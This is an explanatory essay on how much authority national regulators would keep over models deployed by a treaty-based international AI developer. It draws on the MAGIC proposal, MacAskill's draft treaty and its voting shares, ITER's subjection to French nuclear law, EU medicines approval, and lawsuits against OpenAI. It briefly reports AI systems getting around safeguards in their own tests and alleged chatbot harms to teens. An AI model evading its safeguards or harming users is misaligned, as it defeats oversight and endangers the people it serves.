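# National regulators' authority over the deployment of AI models built by an international developer

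## The proposed developer and the regulators it would meet

An international AI developer would be an organisation that countries create by treaty and that alone could build artificial intelligence above a set level. None exists. The idea comes from people who fear that competing companies will build dangerous systems and would rather have one closely guarded facility do the work for everybody. The developer would still have to deploy its models somewhere, and most countries already have authorities with a say over deployment, such as medicines agencies, bank supervisors, data protection offices and consumer protection bodies. It is unsettled how much authority these regulators would keep, partly because the 2023 paper that sets out the idea in its purest form deals almost entirely with who may build a model.

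Suppose the developer releases a general-purpose model that can answer medical questions, and most member states start using it. In one of them, the health ministry finds from the test results that nobody has tried the model on patients' notes in the national language, and wants it kept out of hospitals until somebody has. The ministry does not object to its use in tax offices or schools, and does not think it dangerous in general. Whether the ministry can legally refuse the model depends on the treaty, the country's own law and the form in which the developer offers the model. Even if it can, refusing might not benefit the country, because no other supplier could lawfully build an equally capable model.

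### The MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) They argue that a model can acquire dangerous abilities during training, so inspecting it afterwards is too late. They think control can begin early enough only if development is confined to a single, constantly monitored facility and banned everywhere else.

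Hausenloy and colleagues define the ban by computing power, which they treat as a rough measure of how capable a model will be. Countries that sign the treaty would require cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above a fixed size, and would check on one another's enforcement. The suggested limit is 10^24 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Members would also control exports of AI chips to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it. A footnote sketches a finer scale with two thresholds. Training runs above the lower one would come under mandatory oversight by the country where they take place, with audits and reporting, and runs above the higher one would be prohibited by default. National authorities would therefore still have some work at the training stage, supervising runs between the two thresholds and enforcing the ban.

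Narrow systems stay outside the monopoly, and the paper gives medical imaging as an example, so hospitals could go on buying software that reads scans from ordinary companies. The health ministry would have difficulty only with the general model. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold as better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, and each reduction would widen the range of AI with only one lawful source.

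The paper proposes sharing benefits widely but gives few details. The first products would be scientific results from specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Members would share these results equitably, since passing a discovery to one more country costs little or nothing. Someone would first have to verify that the results posed no safety risk, but the paper does not specify who. General-purpose systems might follow if the consortium could show that it controlled them. The paper's only remark on who would use them is that if they are "deployed by member states", the profits will need to be distributed fairly.

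That phrase is weak evidence that members would control deployment. It places deployment with the members rather than the consortium, and a reader who favours national control could take it to mean that each member decides for itself. But the sentence is about money. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say whose law governs deployment, whether a member may decline a model, or whether a member that declines still collects its share of what the others earn. The last question matters because a country that forfeited its share by refusing a model would lose money for being cautious. The paper also leaves out the legislation needed to enforce the training ban itself, so its silence on deployment law is part of a wider decision to leave the legal detail for later.

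### How near such a developer is

The closest matches to the proposed developer are two international efforts from the autumn of 2026, though neither is very close. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that pools public computing capacity and private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that its initial funding exceeds €1 billion and that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have committed €800 million of that over five years, and the laboratory will be a non-profit, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Paperjam's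 *IA* reports that each government's contribution is still undecided.

This laboratory is neither exclusive nor worldwide. Its founders want to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers, which assumes that those suppliers will keep operating. An earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission had a similar outline, and *Frontier AI initiative*, a briefing by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), approved of its intention to hand over successful projects once private capital could take them on. Such a handover would be nearly the opposite of a monopoly. A health ministry that disliked an EFAI model could send its hospitals to another supplier, which it could not do if the developer were exclusive.

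The other effort would supervise models without building any. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal to keep the most advanced AI under human control. It warns that capable systems have recently got around the safeguards in their own tests. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries backed it at the launch, according to the Finnish-language statement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By mid-October more than 30 countries had backed it, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

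The leaders want companies to test models before release and to let qualified outsiders assess them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They want governments to agree on common standards and to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask United Nations members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. In a similar pledge of 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to warn one another of serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

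The political effort of late 2026 is going into oversight of models that companies build, and nothing in the call suggests a joint developer. An overseer could exist alongside national regulators without displacing any of them, or it could become more powerful. Evidence on how regulators would fare against a joint developer therefore has to come from treaty drafts, existing law and other fields in which countries have shared a technology or a supplier.

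### Training, release and deployment

Much of the confusion comes from the word "develop", which can cover three separate acts. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Release is the developer's decision to make the model available, through paid access over the internet while the model stays on the developer's machines, a licence to run a copy, or publication of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Deployment is putting a released model to use in a particular country and setting, such as the admissions desk of a hospital. The developer handles training and release, but somebody else usually handles deployment and does so under local law.

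An exclusive right to train AI models stops others from training them, but does not give its holder a right to have the resulting models accepted. Patents work the same way. A company with a patent on a medicine can stop rivals from making it, but may not sell it in a country whose regulator has not approved it. A treaty could go further and require members to admit whatever the developer released, but it would have to include that obligation explicitly.

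The argument that the treaty implies an unwritten obligation to accept the developer's models is weak in the hospital case. Lawyers do sometimes read unstated powers into a treaty when an organisation could not do its job without them, and a developer might seem unable to do its job if nobody had to accept its models. But while the ministry keeps the model off the wards, the developer can still train it, sell it in every other member state and sell it to the reluctant state's tax office. The argument would be stronger if many members refused at once, or if the treaty financed the developer from deployment fees.

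Whom a regulator can reach also depends on how the model is released. With paid access, the developer runs the model and can switch it off for one country or one kind of customer, so a ministry could address its order to the developer as well as to the hospitals. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them, and regulators can do little except set rules for users. MAGIC fits neither pattern well. Hausenloy and colleagues want its hardware isolated from the internet, as nuclear weapons systems are, which rules out selling online access from the facility. For members to deploy anything, a copy would have to leave the facility, and the paper does not describe how.

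Another reason to keep release and deployment apart is that a test at the developer's site cannot answer every question about a hospital in another country. Komaitis bases this argument on the history of the internet, where no single body ever ran the network and security teams grew up close to the problems they handled. He suggests that a researcher in Nairobi may notice risks related to language or public-sector use that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. He wants national or regional centres to judge whether a system suits the institutions and people it will serve, as well as whether it is safe in the abstract. Komaitis thinks a government that depends entirely on assessments made elsewhere cannot meaningfully decide how AI should be used.

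His article is an argument by analogy and reports no trials of any model, but it draws a sound distinction between properties a model has wherever it is used and properties that depend on the setting. Its ability to help someone build a weapon is of the first kind. Its error rate on clinical notes in a language that made up a very small share of its training data is of the second. The health ministry's concern is also of the second kind, and an international laboratory has no special advantage in resolving it.

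The same distinction also limits what a country can claim. The case for national discretion is strongest when the risk falls on people whose own government accepted it. If careless deployment in one member state lets a model break into computers in another, the harm is no longer local, and the second country can fairly object to leaving the decision with the first.

### Three layers of law

A model released in a country is subject to many existing laws, most of which predate the technology. The lowest layer is general law, which applies to any product. Consumer protection law forbids misleading claims about what a service can do, data protection law governs the use of personal information, and liability law determines who pays when a product injures someone. General law can stop an AI service even without a statute on AI. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop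 processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service after making changes that included an age check.

Sector-specific rules also apply, and they depend more on how a model is used than on the technology. In the European Union, software counts as a medical device when its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. A general-purpose model will tend to fall outside that definition, but a tool built on it to triage emergency patients is a medical device, and the company that builds the tool has to show that it is safe and works. Bank supervisors and aviation authorities impose their own requirements, chiefly on the banks, airlines and manufacturers they already supervise.

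The third layer is law written specifically for AI, and the EU AI Act is the most complete example. The Act places some duties on the provider, who develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, and others on the deployer, who uses a system under its own authority.

All three layers can apply to one hospital at the same time. The patient's notes are personal data, the sorting tool is a medical device, and the AI Act may class the use as high-risk. The duties are divided among the international developer, the software company that built the tool on its model, and the hospital. International organisations are commonly immune from national courts, but any immunity the developer had would not obviously extend to the software company or the hospital. A regulator with no power over the developer might therefore still have considerable power over the other two.

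### Blocking and conditioning

A country that is unhappy with a model can block its deployment or condition it. A block can cover the whole territory, one sector or one task. Conditioning means allowing deployment on terms. A country might set a minimum age for users, or restrict certain uses to people with a licence, so that doctors but not patients may consult the model about a dose. It might also require tests on local data before a hospital switches the model on, or require prompt reports of any error that harms a patient. The ministry in the example wants something between blocking and conditioning, a narrow block that local testing would lift.

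A hospital can meet some regulatory conditions without the developer's help, such as reporting errors and keeping the model away from unlicensed staff. Serious local testing is harder because testers need access to the model on terms the developer controls, and a consortium that guards its systems like military secrets may refuse. If only the developer can meet a condition and it refuses to, the condition is in effect a ban. Regulators could impose such a ban by accident, and a government that wanted a ban without announcing one could do so deliberately.

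Where the state runs the hospitals, the ministry can refuse a model without any regulatory power by declining to buy it. It needs legal power to block the model only if it also wants to bind private hospitals or stop doctors from using the model on their own accounts. Buying decisions are the easiest to overlook when drafting a treaty. They are also awkward to override by treaty, because requiring a state to admit a product is a much weaker demand than requiring the state to buy it.

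### Three views

Under the first view, local law applies in full to the developer's models, as it does to a foreign company's, and the ministry may keep the model out of hospitals on any grounds that law allows. Under the second, the members make a joint decision that binds them all, as in the draft treaty "Intelsat for AGI", so the ministry would have to object before the vote. Under the third, an international body clears the model as safe, and each country then gives or withholds its own approval. Vaccines are handled similarly, with the World Health Organization prequalifying a vaccine and national regulators deciding whether it may be sold in their countries.

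## View one: local law applies in full

The first view has a practical advantage, since most of the law it relies on already exists. But legislators wrote that law with companies in mind, and some of it fits an organisation owned by governments poorly.

### Why local regulators should keep their role

If the model misreads clinical notes in the national language, the injured patients live in that country, its health service must treat them again, and its courts hear their complaints. The developer's governing council would learn of such errors through reports and weigh them against the model's benefits elsewhere. A national regulator sees the harm directly. But it has little reason to care about users abroad, so this argument is weaker where a model could do damage across borders.

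Voters can punish a government whose medicines agency lets a dangerous product through, but they have no comparable power over an international council. ITER, a fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France, suggests how such a council might work. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2007), the ITER council seeks consensus on most questions and otherwise votes, with each member's vote weighted to reflect its contribution. If the developer adopted that rule, a small country whose hospitals relied on the developer's model would have almost no influence over it except through its own regulators.

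The developer would also test its own products, and its members might share the income from them. In an ordinary market, competitors have an incentive to expose one another's faults, and unhappy customers can leave. An exclusive developer would face neither pressure. This is why governments usually supervise monopoly suppliers of water and electricity more closely than they supervise shops. For the same reason, an exclusive AI developer needs outside supervision more than a private company does, even if its staff are careful and its purpose is public.

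### Consumer protection law

Consumer protection law would matter most if the developer offered a model directly to the public, for instance as a paid chatbot that answers medical questions. In the European Union, the main text is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which forbids traders from misleading consumers. It defines a trader as any natural or legal person acting for purposes relating to its trade, business, craft or profession. An intergovernmental laboratory could argue that it is not a trader because its purposes are purely public.

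A German health insurer made much the same argument and lost. BKK Mobil Oil, a statutory fund under public law, warned its members online in December 2008 that anyone who left would have to stay with the new insurer for 18 months and might pay more. It did not mention that members could cancel early if the new insurer demanded an extra contribution. An association that polices unfair competition objected. The fund took the text down and admitted the error, but it refused to sign a promise backed by a penalty, arguing that the directive did not cover a non-profit public body.

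The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *BKK v Wettbewerbszentrale* (2013). It held that a body's status under national law is irrelevant because "trader" must mean the same thing throughout the Union. It also held that the definition does not exclude public-law bodies or bodies with a task in the public interest. The fund's members were consumers, and its statement could have misled them into a choice they would not otherwise have made.

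This is good authority for the first view, with some gaps. The CJEU described a trader as someone who carries out a "gainful activity". The insurer made no profit either, so charging for a service is probably enough, but a developer that gave its models away could argue that it is not a trader. The insurer was a German body and could not plead immunity. The directive protects only consumers, so it would not cover a misleading claim to a hospital's purchasing department.

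The directive is also of limited use for setting national conditions. It fully harmonises the rules on practices that harm consumers' economic interests, so an EU country cannot add stricter ones. It does not affect national health and safety rules. Under the directive, a consumer authority could act on a false claim about the chatbot's accuracy, but the health ministry would need another law to require tests on local patients' notes.

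American law is less certain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, may act against unfair or deceptive practices by "persons, partnerships, or corporations". No court seems to have considered whether an intergovernmental body is any of these. The closest guidance concerns American states. In 1989 the FTC issued a rule declaring certain state restrictions on optometrists' businesses unfair. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in *California State Board of Optometry v. Federal Trade Commission* (1990), because "person" does not ordinarily include a sovereign and Congress had not clearly said otherwise.

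The developer's members would be sovereign states, so it could cite that decision. But the D.C. Circuit relied on a distinction between a state acting as a sovereign, for example when it regulates a profession, and a state acting as a business, and selling access to a chatbot looks like business. Much of the court's reasoning also depended on the constitutional position of American states, which an international organisation does not share.

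The word "corporation" raises a separate difficulty, because the FTC Act limits it to bodies that do business for their own profit or that of their members. In 1969, another appeals court held in *Community Blood Bank of Kansas City Area Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* that a charitable blood bank fell outside the definition. A developer that only covered its costs might fall outside it too. One that paid its profits to member governments, as the MAGIC proposal seems to envisage, would have a weaker case for exemption. The FTC could instead call the developer a "person", although that would make the profit test largely redundant. Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence in the law implementing the treaty.

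### The states' suits against OpenAI

American states have their own consumer protection laws, and several are using them against OpenAI. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September.

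The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how thoroughly it tests the product. This second allegation falls under ordinary consumer law because it concerns a seller's statements about its goods. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. No court has ruled on the claims, and they may all concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards.

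The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, describes Florida's more detailed demands. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe, and from collecting children's data without notice, parental consent and a way to opt out. These demands amount to conditions on deployment, which Florida is seeking without any licensing power over AI.

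A health ministry that wanted a model tested before doctors used it would find this method slow. Forty-two attorneys general joined litigation against Meta in 2023, and Meta did not settle until August 2026, when it resolved claims from nearly every state for $18 billion and child-safety measures. Consumer suits also tend to come after the injury. Even if immunity did not stop a case against an international developer at the outset, a penalty might deter the developer less than it would deter a company. A company's shareholders bear its fines, but the developer's fines would come out of a budget that member governments fund, possibly including the government that sued.

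### Liability for defective software

Under liability law, an injured patient could bring a claim without waiting for a regulator. A European Parliament summary explains that the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will replace product liability rules from 1985 and extend the definition of a product to software. The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date one day earlier in May.

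A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. This matters for a large AI model, because even its developer may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Claimants have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation ends 10 years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*.

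Suppose a company builds an emergency triage tool on the developer's model. Because the model misreads an abbreviation, the tool sends home a patient who is having a heart attack. The company is liable as the manufacturer of the tool. The developer can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component, and the patient may claim full damages from either. If the developer were immune, the patient could still recover from the company, so the company would want the developer to promise reimbursement before it built anything. Liability law can therefore make local firms unwilling to bring a model into hospitals on unfavorable terms, even though it cannot bar the model itself.

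A developer that published its model's weights for free might owe patients nothing under these rules, because the directive exempts free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that built a commercial tool on the free model would still be liable for the tool.

### Rules that bind the hospital and the bank

Sector regulators may be the least affected by the developer's special status, because they can act through the local businesses that use its model. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, for example, the company that sells the triage tool must state what the tool is for, which determines how strictly the law treats it. It must then gather clinical evidence that the tool works for that purpose. An independent assessment body examines the evidence and the company's quality controls, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. Once hospitals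 are using the tool, the company must report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death.

These duties give the regulator considerable influence over the international developer's model, even though none of them falls on the developer. If the developer altered the model without notice, the company could no longer show that the tool on the ward was the one it had tested. The company would have to get the developer to promise stable versions or stop selling the tool. A hospital that built its own tool on the model would not need the certificate, but it would have to document that the tool was safe and explain why no equivalent product on the market met its patients' needs.

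The device rules may not apply when a doctor types a patient's symptoms into a general chatbot, because nobody has built a tool for that purpose. The authorities would then have to rely on data protection law, professional discipline and the hospital's duty of care.

In banking, the regulated user is easier to identify. A bank that used the model to screen payments for fraud would have to comply with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. The bank remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties when it buys a computing service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank must have a plan to move the work elsewhere or back in-house. A developer that refused outside inspections could not sign such a contract, so the bank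 could not lawfully use its model for that function.

As a last resort, a national supervisor can act more directly by ordering banks to suspend their use of a technology supplier's service, if EU authorities have designated that supplier as critical to the financial sector. The suspension lasts until the supplier deals with the risks those authorities have identified. A bank's plan for leaving a monopoly supplier would be awkward, because the bank could not switch to an equally capable model and would probably have to keep an older system ready.

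One fair complaint about this method is that it makes hospitals, banks and small software companies answer for faults they can neither see nor fix. They can protect themselves only by bargaining with the developer for information, and a single clinic has little power against a monopoly. A treaty could help by making the developer give local users the documents and test access their regulators require.

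### ITER and the French nuclear regulator

The best evidence that an international developer could work under a national regulator is ITER, the fusion project in France, which already does. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, signed its treaty in November 2006. Article 14 of the text published by the IAEA requires the ITER Organization to obey French law on nuclear and radiation safety, licensing, nuclear materials, the health of workers and the public, the environment, and security against malicious acts. Under another article, the organisation's immunities do not reduce this duty. The members' council also needs Euratom's agreement for decisions on Article 14 matters, so the other six members cannot outvote Euratom, the host party, on safety.

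The drafters had to write this in because an international organisation's immunity is absolute unless it expressly gives it up, according to *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation*, a 2009 analysis by Grammatico-Vidal, a lawyer at the French agency that supports the project. France and ITER also had to agree on access for inspectors, because officials may not enter the organisation's premises without its consent. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a looser arrangement. Grammatico-Vidal explains that its founding terms do not put it under French nuclear law, but in 2000 it promised France equivalent safety guarantees for its large accelerators.

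The French nuclear regulator, ASN, has used its power. In 2013 it set "hold points" for ITER's fusion reactor, stages that ITER may not begin without ASN's approval. ITER asked in February 2021 to start assembling the reactor's core, and on 25 January 2022 ASN refused in a letter, *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022). ITER had not shown that it could keep workers' exposure to radiation within limits. It had not finished designing the shielding, whose weight affects the structure that supports the reactor, and its model of the building left out the most severe earthquake. The first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the fusion reaction, had also arrived with the wrong dimensions, which put the planned welding in doubt. ASN urged ITER to avoid hard-to-reverse work on those sections.

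ITER's head of safety, Perrier (2022), wrote in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that the refusal had not affected the assembly schedule so far. The hold covered the welding of the first two sections, which ITER itself considered irreversible. ITER could still lower a section into the reactor pit, and did so in May 2022. Later that year it announced a further delay after finding manufacturing defects in the vessel and corrosion in the thermal shields. In 2023 it lifted the section out again for repair, as ASN's report for that year records.

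The hold probably made that repair easier, because ITER had not yet welded the section to its neighbour. But the regulator had warned about dimensions, and the section had to come out because of corrosion. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said it had to be removed so that the pipes on the shield could be repaired, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. The regulator's 2022 inspections also found a lack of safety culture in how ITER handled some manufacturing faults, ASN reported. That finding bears on the idea that a public body can judge its own work, because ITER needed an outsider to insist on proper evidence even though it has no shareholders or competitors.

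The restriction has lasted for years. The regulator, called ASNR since a merger in 2025, stated in its report for that year that assembly of the vessel still required its authorisation and that ITER planned to apply in 2026. Meanwhile, ITER has continued lowering sections into the pit. According to an ITER press release, it had six of the nine in place by July 2026 and expected to position the last in 2027.

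For a health ministry, though, the precedent is limited. Article 14 applies the law of the host state because the reactor and its dangers are in one place. It does not let the Indian or Japanese regulator stop work. An equivalent clause for AI would put the developer's facility under the safety law of the country where it stands, but would not cover a hospital in another member state. To support the first view, a treaty would have to name the law of every member state in which anyone deploys the model, and add consumer and data protection, which Article 14 leaves out. The ITER members also had a strong reason to accept French law, since they wanted to build a nuclear installation in France. Members of an AI treaty might not feel the same need to accept the law of every country that used the model.

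The ITER treaty is also much less helpful to anyone seeking compensation. Article 15 requires the organisation to pay for damage it is legally liable for, but its council approves the details, and the article expressly preserves immunity. If the cost exceeded the available budget and insurance, the members would have to agree unanimously to provide more money. Under the same terms, a patient with a claim against an AI developer could wait a long time for compensation.

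### Delay and fragmentation

The main practical objection is that dozens of separate regimes would slow deployment. A developer facing fifty medicines agencies would have to answer fifty sets of questions, and it would probably serve the largest countries first. Patients elsewhere would go without a useful tool because of paperwork. Conflicting conditions could also force the developer to maintain many versions of one model, which creates its own safety problems.

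ITER offers some support for this worry. A presentation by ITER's Alain Becoulet lists trouble with the regulator among several causes of the project's delays. But the regulator also recorded manufacturing defects and corrosion, which would have required repairs under any system. It is hard to separate the time regulation wasted from the time needed to deal with real faults.

The French regulator also changed its requirements when they did not suit the reactor. ITER said it could not produce a complete safety case for the reactor's whole life before running the early experiments, and proposed building the case in stages. ASN found this appropriate for an exploratory project but warned that ITER might reach a later stage and be unable to show it was safe. On 14 April 2026 the regulator exempted the vacuum vessel from rules for pressure equipment, because magnetic forces rather than coolant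 pressure determine how strong the vessel has to be (ITER, 2026). The vessel remains under nuclear safety supervision. Local law can evidently adapt to an unusual international product. However, this took years of discussion between one regulator and one organisation, and fifty regulators could not all give a model that much attention.

There would be fewer separate regimes than countries. The EU's rules on unfair practices and product liability are largely the same in all 27 countries, and a medical device certificate is valid throughout the Union. Separate authorities can also settle jointly with a company, as the American states did with Meta. Most consumer and liability law does not require advance approval, so it would not delay a release. Delays would mostly affect uses such as triage, where regulators already expect evidence before anyone relies on a product.

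Some of the remaining differences between countries are worth the burden they impose, because only a local test can show how a model handles local patients' notes. Regulators could still share a single test result for dangers that are the same everywhere, while each decides for itself whether a hospital may use the model.

However, if a model detects sepsis earlier than existing methods, some patients the model could have saved will die while a country spends a year checking it. A regulator can reduce these deaths by allowing supervised use in a few hospitals while it collects local evidence. Countries without the staff to run such a trial would have to wait for results from elsewhere or accept the model untested.

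## View two: members decide together and are bound

Under the second view, the developer's members would examine each model together and vote once on its release. A country that cannot run its own hospital trials would gain the most from sharing this work. If its health ministry lost the vote, the ministry could not keep the model out of hospitals on its own authority.

### Why one decision might be better than many

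When a model's dangers cross borders, separate national decisions leave every country dependent on the least careful government. But this justifies only a joint power to refuse the model. A country that keeps the model out of its hospitals endangers nobody abroad, so supporters of the second view need reasons other than safety for binding more cautious members to a joint approval.

One reason for making joint decisions binding is that this would avoid the delays of separate national reviews. Few governments employ people who can evaluate the most advanced models, but a shared assessment could draw on specialists from every member.

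If deployment income pays for training, a large country that refuses the model can also leave the other members paying more of the cost. It could threaten refusal to bargain for something unrelated, such as the next data centre. A government might refuse a model to protect a local software company, even if this harms its own patients. A binding vote would prevent this, but it would also override honest objections, and outsiders often cannot tell which ones are honest.

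Members also have a voice before the decision. A government benefits when the others accept a vote it has won, so they can fairly ask it to do the same when it loses. Otherwise a government could vote to release a model, ban it at home and still collect its share of the income from countries that took the risk of deploying it.

### MacAskill's draft treaty

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill sketched an organisation of this kind in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He called it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation through which governments once shared communications satellites, and attached a treaty in plain English. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and other countries could join later. Members would need the organisation's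 approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the MAGIC limit. The organisation would hire one or more companies to build its models and would own the models.

The draft lists "When to deploy a model" among the organisation's major decisions, along with releasing a model's weights. No national authority has to approve the model afterwards. Members promise to abide by the organisation's other agreements, and enforcing those agreements is also a major decision. Together, these terms could oblige an outvoted member to admit a model.

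However, the draft never states that obligation. It lets countries buy access to models but does not require them to. It also promises that nobody will use the organisation's AI to violate a country's sovereignty. A ministry could cite that promise to oppose a model it did not want, although the wording seems aimed at aggression and persecution.

MacAskill describes the note as work in progress, almost certainly wrong in its details, and part of a line of research he does not plan to continue. He mainly wanted to slow AI development at dangerous moments and to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence, so the missing approval step is poor evidence of what he thinks about national regulators. The note is still useful because it has a voting rule that others can test, while most proposals on this scale, as he points out, stay very general.

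### Counting the votes

The Forethought draft bases votes on each holder's share in the organisation. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked members. Half of that 10% would be divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other members, including companies, but companies would get no votes.

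A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes. If countries held all the shares, the United States and the other founders would have 67% and could release a model even if every non-founder objected. No release could pass without the United States, because all the other countries together would have only 48%. The founders would clear the threshold by only a third of a percentage point, and the smaller founders would hold almost two points each on average. If one of average size voted no, the United States would need support from a non-founder.

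American influence grows if some of the shares carry no votes:

| Shares that carry votes | United States | United States and other founders |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | 100% |

If companies bought the whole 23%, or nobody did, the United States alone could approve a release. If the 10% carried votes, it would lose that power once countries had bought more than one percentage point of the 23%. But those shares would go on sale in stages, so the United States might well have that power at first. The draft is unclear about whether the 10% carries votes. It gives voting rights to countries, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and some countries in good standing would not be members.

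MacAskill's explanation of the plan requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, a further safeguard that the treaty text in his appendix omits. The United States would therefore need the agreement of at least five of the other eight founders. This would prevent it from approving a release alone, but would not help countries outside the founding group. A country of 10 million people would receive roughly 0.03% of the equity from the reserved 10%, but a seat on the board of governors requires more than 1% of the investment.

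The health ministry would also want to know which decisions count as major. The phrase "when to deploy a model" might not cover the terms of deployment, such as a requirement to test it on local patients' notes, although MacAskill's explanation refers more broadly to deployment decisions. Neither wording mentions withdrawing a model that is already in use. If withdrawal is an ordinary decision, it takes a simple majority, and the United States could order or prevent it alone. If it is a major decision, slightly more than a third of the votes could keep a faulty model in hospitals. A better treaty would make it difficult to release a model but easy to suspend one already in use.

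The founders would also have physical means of control. Leaders of each founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If engineers could make it work, the organisation would split the encrypted weights among the founders, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the weights. MacAskill intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project. They would be of little use to a health regulator, because shutting down a data centre would cut off users in other countries too.

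A country that cared mainly about its own deployment rules might do better outside the organisation. A non-member in good standing could buy access to the models and receive some of the profits without promising to follow the organisation's agreements. It would give up its influence, the larger profits that come with investment, and the right to buy advanced AI chips.

### How the European Union approves medicines

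The European Union has approved some medicines jointly since 1995, and its experience is better evidence for the second view than any draft treaty. Under *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), a single marketing authorisation is valid in every EU country, and a refusal prohibits sale in all of them. This centralised procedure is compulsory for biotechnology medicines and several other groups of medicines, and optional for other innovative medicines. National agencies still authorise many ordinary medicines.

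A company sends one application to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A committee made up largely of experts nominated by EU countries has 210 days to judge the medicine's quality, safety and efficacy, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The committee can ask a laboratory to test the product and send inspectors to the factory unannounced. A company that disagrees with the committee's opinion can request a re-examination.

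The European Commission then drafts a decision within 15 days. If the draft departs from the committee's opinion, the Commission must explain why in detail. National governments normally have 22 days to comment in writing and can ask for a full meeting of their representatives. If a government raises an important new scientific question, the application goes back to the EMA. Otherwise the governments' representatives vote, and the Commission takes the final decision.

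This procedure would give the health ministry a better chance than a vote weighted by investment would. A small country with good evidence can send an application back, whatever its share of the vote. Whether anyone has tried the model on clinical notes in a particular language is a specific, scientific question, so it ought to qualify.

An EU authorisation can also carry conditions. The committee can recommend limits on how doctors use a medicine, or further studies once it is on sale. For seriously ill patients who lack a good treatment, the Commission can approve a medicine before the full clinical data are available. That approval must be renewed every year, and the company must complete the missing studies. A joint decision on an AI model could similarly allow hospital use only in languages for which the developer had submitted test results. The ministry would get the protection it wanted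 without needing a veto, if it could persuade the committee.

Seven months is a long time to review an AI model when developers replace their best models several times a year. The EU has just adopted new medicines legislation that takes effect on 23 December 2026 and applies mostly from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The 2004 rules govern approvals until then. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the final compromise text of the new regulation, cuts the committee's time to 180 days, which may still be too slow for AI.

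Medicines law speeds up updates by sorting them by risk. A company can make the least important changes at once and notify the EMA afterwards, while the most important need a full assessment first. An AI treaty could copy this, but classifying the changes would be harder, because a little extra training to make a model more polite might also alter how it reads an abbreviation in a patient's notes.

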